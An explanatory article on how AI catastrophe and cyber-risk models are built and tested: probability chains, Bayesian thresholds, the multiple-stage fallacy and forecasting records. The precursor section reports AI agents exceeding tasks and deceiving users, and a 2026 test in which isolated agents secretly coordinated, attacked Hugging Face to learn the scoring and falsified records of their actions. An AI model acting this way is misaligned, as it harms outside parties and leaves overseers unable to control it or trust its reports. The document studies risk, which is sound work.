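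In two models, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI appeared to *reduce* harm. The simulated experts reasoned that current tools might mislead a skilled team or slow it down. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges were often wide and lopsided, while the simulated experts gave narrow and symmetrical ones. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution with the mean

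(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

An estimate with a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40 has a mean of 13.5. Narrowing the range to between 8 and 12 lowers the mean to 10, even though the most likely value is unchanged. Part of the apparent fall in harm may therefore come from the narrower range rather than from AI.

The models also assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards and that defenders do not improve. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with relative judgments, such as which defences to strengthen first. They also hope that publishing specific figures will help other experts pinpoint where they disagree.

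### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

AI companies have published thresholds at which a system would need stronger safeguards, but most use vague terms such as "meaningful uplift" to an attacker. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing these terms with probabilities calculated using a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

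SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but their structure is close to a simple chain, and they can't show how success at one step changes the probability of another. A fuller network can work in both directions. Take an invented example with three nodes:

- There is a 30% chance that criminals have an AI system that writes expert-level phishing emails.
- If they have it, there is a 60% chance of a surge in successful phishing this year. If not, the chance is 10%.
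- If they have it, there is a 20% chance that total losses will become intolerable. If not, the chance is 2%.

Before any news arrives, the risk of intolerable losses is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%. After a surge, the probability that criminals have the system rises to (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%, and the risk of intolerable losses rises to 15%. If a regulator had set its threshold at 10%, the risk would now exceed it, even though nobody had observed the AI system itself.

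Jackson and colleagues would fill in the tables with benchmark results, tests by hired attackers, incident reports and expert opinion. They suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small number of cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. For example, if an expert's estimate of 30% counts as 3 successes in 10 attacks, and 12 of the next 20 real attacks succeed, the new estimate is (3 + 12) / (10 + 20) = 50%. The expert's estimate has less influence as data accumulate.

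They illustrate the approach with AI-assisted phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold. They add that society must decide how much risk is intolerable, as this cannot be determined statistically.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, compares the two approaches. SaferAI's models describe particular attacks in detail, while the threshold approach tries to represent the wider system, including defences. The drawback of the threshold approach is the number of probabilities it needs. If three nodes with four possible states each point to another node, that node needs probabilities for 64 combinations, and hardly any of them would have data. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it struggles to represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to one another.

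### Where the numbers come from

| Model | What it estimates | Main source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 | One analyst's judgment |
| Bates | Distribution of the probability of catastrophe, if AGI is invented | Survey of 42 people |
| Murray and colleagues | Expected yearly harm from nine kinds of cyberattack | Crime data and assumptions for the baseline; human or simulated judgment, tied to benchmarks, for the effect of AI |
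| Jackson and colleagues | Probability that a risk has crossed a threshold | Data, tests and expert judgment combined |

Progress in AI changes some of these inputs much more than others, and it affects the cyber models most. For the AI of late 2025, Murray and colleagues used scores of 55% on most of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% on BountyBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had scored about 20% on Cybench. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described the complete takeover of a fully patched, well-protected company network by AI as a low-probability event. But they also cite an investigation, published in November 2025 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, which found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign without human help, although people still chose the targets.

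An analyst rerunning SaferAI's models today would need newer benchmark scores. Once AI systems can do nearly all the benchmark tasks, the models' estimates of harm will be higher, but further AI progress will barely raise them, because the benchmarks have no harder tasks. Experts at the workshop also worried about this, and welcomed a move towards more realistic tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

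The baseline is also going out of date. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that as criminals' undetected use of AI grows, it becomes harder to find out how often attacks succeed without it. Researchers may then have to measure AI's effect in experiments that give it to some volunteers and not to others.

Carlsmith's total is much less sensitive to this progress. Capable AI agents make his first premise more likely, but even if it were certain, the total would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9% with his other numbers unchanged. His two lowest probabilities, both 40%, concern how hard it is to make AI safe and whether humans could stop a system that sought power, and a hacking test provides little evidence about either. Bates's estimate is conditional on AGI being invented, so evidence that AGI is coming sooner changes the estimate only if it also changes people's views of the later steps.

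## When does multiplying component probabilities give the wrong answer?

The product rule is exact, so multiplying gives the wrong answer only when the component probabilities are wrong or the chain leaves out other ways the outcome can happen. The most damaging mistakes are treating steps that share a cause as independent and erring slightly in the same direction at every step. Either can make a risk look several times smaller than it is.

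### Steps that share a cause

Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, A, B and C, and an analyst gives each a 20% chance. If the steps are unrelated, the chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a "bad world", in which AI companies are racing each other and governments do not enforce safety rules. In the bad world each step has a 60% chance, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. Seen on its own, every step still has a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. An analyst who looked at the steps one at a time would notice nothing wrong. But the chance of all three is now

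0.2 × 0.6³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 4.4%

This is more than five times the first answer, and nearly all of it comes from the bad world. The product rule gives the same result if the analyst uses the right conditional probabilities:

| Step | Chance of a bad world, given the earlier steps | Chance of this step, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 8% |
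| C | 90% | 55% | 4.4% |

Each step that happens is evidence that the world is a bad one, so the next step becomes more likely. The mistake was to use 20% for B and C, because that is their probability before any step has happened.

Dependence can also lower the chance of all three events happening. If A is an accident that frightens governments into acting, the probabilities of B and C might each fall to 5%, and the chance of all three would be 0.05%.

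Joe Carlsmith and one of his reviewers, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagree about how governments would react to a warning. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares expects people to waste any warning they get, and points out that Covid did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith replies that if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, there would be an extreme backlash, including bans on research. Soares grants that this might happen, but thinks an AI system able to do so much damage could probably defeat humanity altogether. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this point and was considering raising the probability of his fifth premise, that humanity permanently loses power, to reflect a closer link with the fourth, that AI systems seek power and do great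 damage.

### Small errors in the same direction

Suppose six steps each have a true probability of 75%, so their product is 17.8%. An analyst who estimates each at 60%, a fifth too low, gets 4.7%, about a quarter of the true figure, even though none of the six estimates looks unreasonable. An analyst who estimates each at 90%, a fifth too high, gets 53%, about three times the true figure.

Unrelated errors do less harm than errors in the same direction because they partly cancel. If each of the six estimates is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.2, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.6, compared with a factor of 3 if all six are too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review by the psychologist Donald MacGregor, therefore warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

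In AI risk models, errors in the component probabilities are likely to be correlated. The same analyst often estimates every step, and someone who underestimates how capable AI systems will become may give several steps too low a probability.

### Routes that the chain leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities along a chain of steps gives the probability of reaching an outcome by one route. If that route has a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe and two independent routes have chances of 3% and 2%, the chance of catastrophe by at least one route is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 9.7%. The result from a single chain is therefore a lower bound on the total risk, provided that its component probabilities are right. If they are too high, the model can overstate the risk even when it leaves out several routes.

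Carlsmith's chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* deliberately leaves out some routes to catastrophe, such as AI giving the wrong people too much power. Carlsmith thinks nearly all catastrophes involving power-seeking AI would include his last three premises, so any missing route of that kind would have to skip an earlier one. For example, somebody might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or people might fail to build safe systems even though doing so is easy. Carlsmith doubts that such routes come close to making up half of the risk. Even if they made up half, adding them would only raise his total from 5% to 10%.

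In less well-studied areas the gap may be larger. Jackson and colleagues say in their report on the 2026 workshop that modellers can cover only a small share of possible scenarios, so many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can still help someone choose between two protective measures, but it cannot show that a system is safe. For example, if a regulator's limit is 5% and a model that covers half the risk gives 4%, the system passes even though the true risk is 8%.

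Trying to list every route to an outcome can lead to the opposite error, overestimating its probability. In *How Not To Predict The Future*, Hickman (2024), a professional forecaster, describes estimating in September 2022 whether Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She thought of many ways Xi could stop being general secretary, such as dying, retiring, being deposed or taking another title. She gave each a small probability and calculated a 72% chance that none would happen. The average forecast on the same platform was 94%, and Xi was still leader at the end of the year.

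People can't tell very small probabilities apart. If a forecaster lists 30 unrelated ways for something to happen and gives each a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is 26%. If the right figure for each is 0.2%, the chance is 6%. People also give an event a higher probability when they judge its possible forms separately and add them up than when they judge it as a whole, which psychologists call the *unpacking effect*. An event tends to look likely when a forecaster lists many ways it could happen, and unlikely when the list is of things that must all happen.

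### Uncertain inputs

Analysts are rarely sure of a component probability. Suppose an analyst thinks P(A) is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, and thinks the same about P(B given A). Both average 30%, and multiplying the averages gives 9%. That answer is right only if the two uncertain values are unrelated.

| P(A) | P(B given A) | Product | Chance of this row if the values are unrelated | Chance of this row if they always match |
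|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| **Average product** | | | **9%** | **13%** |

In general, for two uncertain quantities *X* and *Y*,

mean(*XY*) = mean(*X*) × mean(*Y*) + cov(*X*, *Y*)

where the covariance, cov(*X*, *Y*), is positive if the two tend to be high together and zero if they are unrelated. Multiplying best guesses gives the right average only if the covariance is zero. Using properly conditional probabilities does not remove this problem. An analyst may correctly ask how likely B is once A has happened and still be too optimistic about both, for the same reason.

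Because *n* parameters form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, five parameters have ten pairwise correlations and ten parameters have 45. Most current AI risk models assume that all of these correlations are zero. The workshop report says this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. But estimating 45 correlations would add 45 more uncertain numbers, which could do more harm than leaving the correlations out. Jackson and colleagues see the growing number of correlations as a strong practical reason to use fewer parameters.

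Modeling the shared cause often requires fewer estimates. A ten-step version of the bad-world example would need only 21 probabilities: one for a bad world and two for each step. However, this approach assumes that a single cause explains all the links between the steps.

Running a simulation does not solve the problem by itself. When Carlsmith drew his premises' probabilities at random from ranges, the spread of the overall probability narrowed somewhat, but he notes that this method misses some correlations. The table also shows why it matters that Bates mixed different people's answers while SaferAI did not. If one expert answers 10% to both questions and another answers 50% to both, the product averages 9% when their answers are mixed and 13% when each expert's answers are kept together.

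**Mean and median.** When the two values in the table are unrelated, the mean product is 9% but the median is only 5%. The gap widens with every step. With six such components, the mean is 0.073% and the median 0.0125%, nearly six times lower. A few combinations in which most values are high produce very large products, which raise the mean but leave the median where it is. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so with many unrelated components it roughly follows a bell curve, and then

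mean / median ≈ exp(*σ*² / 2)

where *σ*² is the variance of the product's logarithm. Each uncertain component adds to *σ*², so the ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The mean is the right figure for betting and for deciding how much to spend on prevention. The median indicates what an analyst would probably find if further research could settle the uncertain values. In Bates's main simulation, the median was about a sixth of the mean.

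### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some writers on AI risk think that multiplying component probabilities tends to give answers that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, gave this criticism its name in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which lists three errors: people multiply probabilities that they have not properly conditioned on the earlier stages, they overlook alternative routes, and they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages.

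The usual example is statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver named six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party convention, and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. Six stages at 50% give 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump then won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never had to pass the sixth stage.

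A shared cause could explain much of the difference. Suppose Silver had allowed a 10% chance that Trump was a far stronger candidate than he seemed, and had put his chance of passing each stage at 90% if he was and about 46% if he wasn't. At the start, Trump's overall chance of passing any given stage would still have been 50%, but his chance of passing all six would have been 6.1%. After he passed four stages, the probability that he was the stronger kind of candidate would have risen from 10% to 63%, and his chance of passing both remaining stages would have risen to 59%.

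The example is weaker evidence against splitting than it appears. Even if the markets' 74% had been right for the last two stages combined from the start, four earlier stages at 50% each would have kept the forecast at 4.6%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015. Traders also knew *how* Trump had won the early contests, while Silver had to average over all the ways he might win them. Events with a 2% chance also sometimes happen. In a review of the failure, quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver made a similar point but still concluded that his early forecasts had been overconfident.

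Silver mostly blamed the lack of a statistical model. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that the percentages were "subjective odds". Silver had not built a formal model because the current nomination system dates only from 1972 and the data on it are patchy. Analysts of AI catastrophe have even less data.

Soares accuses Carlsmith of the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that if people try to look reasonably uncertain, they will give each of *n* steps about 50%, and the answer will be close to 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the question. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own estimates show a small effect of this kind. He gave 77% for a three-step version of the argument and 69% for the six-step version, although he was trying to avoid the fallacy.

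Carlsmith's figures do not show that extra steps lowered his estimate. His report also restates the argument with three premises instead of six, and the overall probability is again about 5%. If the extra steps had lowered his estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher number. But this is weak evidence that the number of steps had no effect, because Carlsmith already knew the answer from the longer version and says he had grown used to thinking in six premises.

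Avoiding extreme probabilities can also make the product too high. If three steps each have a true probability of 5% and a cautious analyst assigns each 20%, the product is 64 times too high. Soares's criticism therefore applies only if the true probabilities are high, and he and Carlsmith mainly disagree about whether they are.

Soares also objects that Carlsmith's argument requires many things to go wrong for a catastrophe, but only one to go right for survival. He sketches a reverse argument in which humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research community is competent and careful. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which are not Soares's estimates, the chance of survival would be only 22.5%. Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive even if some of these conditions fail, for instance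 if a less competent community solved an easy problem. If so, 22.5% is too low because it leaves out other routes to survival, just as a single chain understates the risk of catastrophe by leaving out other routes to it.

Hickman reports a similar complaint from the forecaster Eli Lifland. In Carlsmith's model, there is one path to disaster, and blocking any step prevents it. Lifland suggests that there may instead be many ways to fail and only a few "win conditions". For example, if ten developers build dangerous systems and each has an independent 95% chance of keeping control, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. An analyst who considers only one typical developer would estimate the risk at 5%, although the chance that at least one of the ten loses control is about 40%.

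Carlsmith replies that some claims do require many separate things to be true. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Multiplying small probabilities is correct for such a claim. The forecaster has to find a split that fits the problem and make any shared cause a separate premise. In Trump's case, the forecaster should have asked how likely it was that he was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith also thinks that the AI argument needs at least about three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives, that making it safe is hard, and that people fail to make it safe.

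Not splitting an outcome into steps has a drawback too, because it can hide how many things must be true. Someone who gives an overall probability of 80% to an outcome that requires six steps is committed to an average of about 96% for each, and may not notice this until they write the steps down.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) defends the method more generally. Yudkowsky had criticized his staged estimate of the chance that people frozen after death could one day be revived (cryonics). Kaufman answers that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of only one plausible route to revival. He concedes that an early version had so many catch-all categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons". He also agrees that it is hard to reason as if one had really seen several surprising successes.

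But Kaufman says two examples cannot show that a method is generally bad. He notes that businesses routinely estimate online sales in stages and do much better than by guessing the total. If 10% of visitors to a shop's website put something in their basket and 30% of those pay, 3% of visitors buy something. This works because the shop can count how many people complete each stage, just as researchers could count how many political crises led to genocide. It is good evidence for splitting a problem when each step has a record, but not much evidence for doing so when the steps have never happened.

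### Does splitting a question make people more accurate?

Experiments suggest that estimating the parts of a quantity and multiplying them makes answers more accurate for some questions and less accurate for others. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked about ten quantities. Some people estimated the quantity directly, while others estimated several parts, which the researchers then multiplied. The table shows the typical factor by which the answers were wrong, where 1 is a perfect answer and 2 is twice or half the true value.

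| Quantity | True value | Error, direct guess | Error, split question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
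| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting estimates into parts reduced the error for five of the six large quantities and increased it for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold gain for the large quantities, but they calculated it by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing one by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold. By the same calculation, splitting made the median error for the small quantities about one and a half times as large.

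Splitting probably helped because people have little feeling for numbers in the millions, and it can replace such a number with more familiar ones. This works only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. In the question about Argentine immigrants they were not, and the errors multiplied. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that people should split a question when they are very unsure of the answer, the answer is an extreme number, and they know more about the parts than the whole. The errors in the parts should also not all be in the same direction.

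Splitting questions did little to make people more realistic about their accuracy. Those who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within a tenth of the true value, but only 11% were. For split questions, the figures were 33% and 9%. *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, a study of advanced programming students, found similar overconfidence in forecasts of how long a project would take. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the students' estimates, and splitting the project into smaller tasks made no difference. An AI risk model that relies on experts' ranges may therefore be too confident even if splitting has improved their best guesses.

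These experiments tested estimates of quantities, not the probabilities of unprecedented events. They are most relevant to the cyber models, which include large quantities such as yearly damage in dollars. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to have similar trouble with very small numbers, such as one in 10 million, but did not test any. The steps in Carlsmith's chain may also be no easier to judge than the whole. Someone who can't say how likely an AI catastrophe is may be equally unable to say how likely power-seeking AI systems would be to succeed if four other things had already happened.

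In a review, MacGregor suggests splitting the same problem in several ways and reconciling the results. Hickman tried this for AI risk and got 16.1% with Carlsmith's six steps, but 1.7% with a colleague's model, which splits the problem into whether AI will have the motive, means and opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

Hickman recommends averaging such results, giving more weight to the models that make more sense, and then consulting one's intuition. But her two sets of numbers contradict each other. The first model implied a 16.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, yet in the second she gave only a 10% chance that it would be *able* to cause one. A simple average of about 9% would not resolve the contradiction. She would learn more by working out whether the 10% was too low or some of the probabilities in Carlsmith's chain were too high.

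## How can an AI risk model be tested before any catastrophe?

Researchers can test some parts of an AI risk model, but nobody can yet test its overall probability because the sample is too small. Some 160 countries together produce two or three onsets of instability a year, but there is only one world in which to observe a global catastrophe. Even if the risk were 5% a year, researchers would have to wait about 58 years for a 95% chance of seeing one, because 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.05. At 1% a year, they would have to wait almost 300 years.

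### What zero catastrophes can rule out

If the yearly risk is a constant *u*, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. By the usual 5% standard, a clean record rules out any risk that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is

*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly risk not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
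| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

The four years since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 therefore rule out only enormous risks. They also do little to show which of two models is more accurate. If one model puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 10%, each year without a catastrophe favours the first by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. It would take about 31 such years to favour it by 20 to 1.

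Even these limits hold only if the risk stays constant. AI systems have become much more capable since 2022, and a year without a catastrophe when systems were weak is poor evidence about strong ones. If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody would be left to record it, so anyone who checks the record will find no such catastrophe.

A record without incidents is more useful for testing models of smaller and more frequent harms. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on that risk, although they find little data on most other harms from AI. They also give an example of a prediction that could fail quickly. If a model predicts that AI will multiply yearly damage by ten, and damage does not visibly rise, its builders know they have to review the model.

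### Counting precursor events

A precursor is a smaller or partial event that shares early steps with a catastrophe and happens often enough to be counted. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the closest thing to a list of precursors for loss of control. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has collected 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely.

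A modeller cannot estimate the rate of incidents from these 44 cases. METR chose 18 of them as the most interesting from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 21 come from documents that one company, Anthropic, published about its models. A modeller who compared companies by their number of incidents would penalise the one that reported the most. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

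None of the agents in the catalogue effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 that went further, in an OpenAI test of hacking ability where some tasks were accidentally impossible. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

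The number of precursors in the Hugging Face incident depends on the counting rule. Counting agents gives 700. Counting victims gives five, because OpenAI found that credentials on four other platforms had also been compromised, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Task Force's rule of merging linked events would give one, because the agents were in the same test, used the same message board and acted in the same week. A modeller has to choose a rule before looking at the total.

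A long list of minor precursors is less informative than it looks. Suppose *N* independent incidents occur in a year and none becomes a catastrophe. By the same reasoning as before, the chance that an incident escalates could still be as high as about 3/*N*. If another *N* incidents occur next year, the expected number of catastrophes could be as high as *N* × 3/*N* = 3, however large *N* is. The modeller would get the same bound from knowing only that one year had passed without a catastrophe.

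Counts at several levels of severity are more useful. If a complete register recorded 200 minor, 20 moderate and 2 severe incidents in a year, each level would be ten times rarer than the one below, and a modeller might expect 0.2 catastrophes a year at the next level up. That estimate assumes that the pattern continues, but it is at least partly based on counts. METR grades its incidents into four tiers of overreach and four of deception, which researchers could use in this way if they had a complete register.

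A complete register of incidents depends on the companies. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour in July to discover that its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Among other things, it wants them to determine whether an agent would have done something more severe in other circumstances. This is close to the escalation probability that a modeller needs, and investigators could estimate it by running the same models many times in similar situations.

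Some companies may hesitate to give a regulator evidence against themselves. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues suggested that a trusted third party receive it instead. They pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the same reason.

### Uplift trials and sensitivity analysis

An uplift trial measures how much AI helps with a dangerous task by comparing volunteers who have access to an AI system with volunteers who do not. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the trial's result with the risk model's estimate before adding the result to the model. If the result is added first, it can no longer be used to test that estimate.

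Such trials need many volunteers when success is rare. Researchers need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% at the 5% significance level, and about 2,300 to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. A trial also covers only one or two steps. A hacking exercise, for example, doesn't test whether novices would choose a victim, avoid the police or collect a ransom.

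Sensitivity analysis needs no new data. The modeller changes one input at a time and records how far the result moves. In a chain of multiplied steps, halving any step halves the result, so changing every input by the same percentage reveals nothing. The modeller has to move each input across its own plausible range:

| Step | Best guess | Plausible range | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody releases a dangerous system | 50% | 40–60% | 0.8–1.2% |
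| Somebody tries to use it for an attack | 10% | 1–30% | 0.1–3% |
| The attack succeeds | 20% | 15–25% | 0.75–1.25% |

With these invented figures, almost all the uncertainty comes from the second step, so further research should start there. A related method uses Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the modeller could change the inputs. Jackson and colleagues consider a model more promising if its inputs keep the same ranking by importance when different experts supply the numbers. They add that this does not make the model right, because the experts may all share the same mistake.

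### Scoring the parts that resolve early

Some components of a risk model can be checked long before any catastrophe could happen, and forecasters can score them like any other prediction. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, scores predictions from a survey of 421 people. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

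| Quantity | When forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
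| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most benchmark results well but were less accurate about real-world outcomes. The revenue question had an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that the correct figure would still have led to a forecast of at most about $19 billion. Risk models depend heavily on what people do with AI, so accurate benchmark forecasts provide only modest support for them.

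Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast error, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The three forecasts score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, while answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Three questions prove little, but the weapons forecast is notable because many respondents had doubted that AI could meaningfully help people with only basic training. Epoch AI mentions another study in which biology experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests,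 drastically underestimated this help.

### The existential risk tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including the chance of extinction by 2100. Its organisers included short-term questions to check later whether the most accurate forecasters held particular views on the long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers.

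The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened in AI.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
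| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The four outcomes mostly reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. Multiplying down each column would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that overstates the evidence because it treats the outcomes as independent.

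Forecasters overestimated climate technology, however. Superforecasters expected devices to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general rule such as "forecasters underestimate technology" would therefore also have failed.

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This result is familiar in conflict forecasting. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts and may have beaten the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

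The tournament's most important finding for risk models is that forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk. A modeller therefore could not use their records on the early questions to choose whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. More questions resolve in 2030, and they may be more informative because they look further ahead.

### A ten-step forecast, three years on

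In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten steps to estimate a 0.4% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable human work by 2043 at human cost or less. They took that cost to be $25 an hour. Most models of AI takeover need something similar as an early step, though it is not itself a catastrophe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the essay for a contest whose judges put the chance between about 10% and 45%. Sanders worked at OpenAI, had a doctorate in semiconductor physics and had done well in several forecasting competitions.

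They conceded that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". But they had kept the steps general enough to cover different routes, and had made each step conditional on the earlier ones. For example, they thought that war would become *more* likely once AGI was in sight, because countries without it would have much to lose.

| Step | Probability in 2023 | Direction of the evidence by late 2026 |
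|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for such AI exist | 60% | Up |
| AI can learn skills faster than humans do | 40% | Probably up |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% | Well up |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | Software progress is weak evidence |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | Up |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | None so far |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | None so far |
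| No derailment by war | 70% | None so far |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | None so far |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | None so far |

**Algorithms and learning.** AI reached gold-medal level in the Mathematical Olympiad two years after the essay. METR reports that in July 2026 hundreds of agents divided up research projects and assigned one another work for days without human instructions. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The learning step is less certain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that many skills take people years to learn because each attempt has to wait for the result of the last. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* suggests that millions of copies could learn on the job and share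 what they learn, which might avoid this delay.

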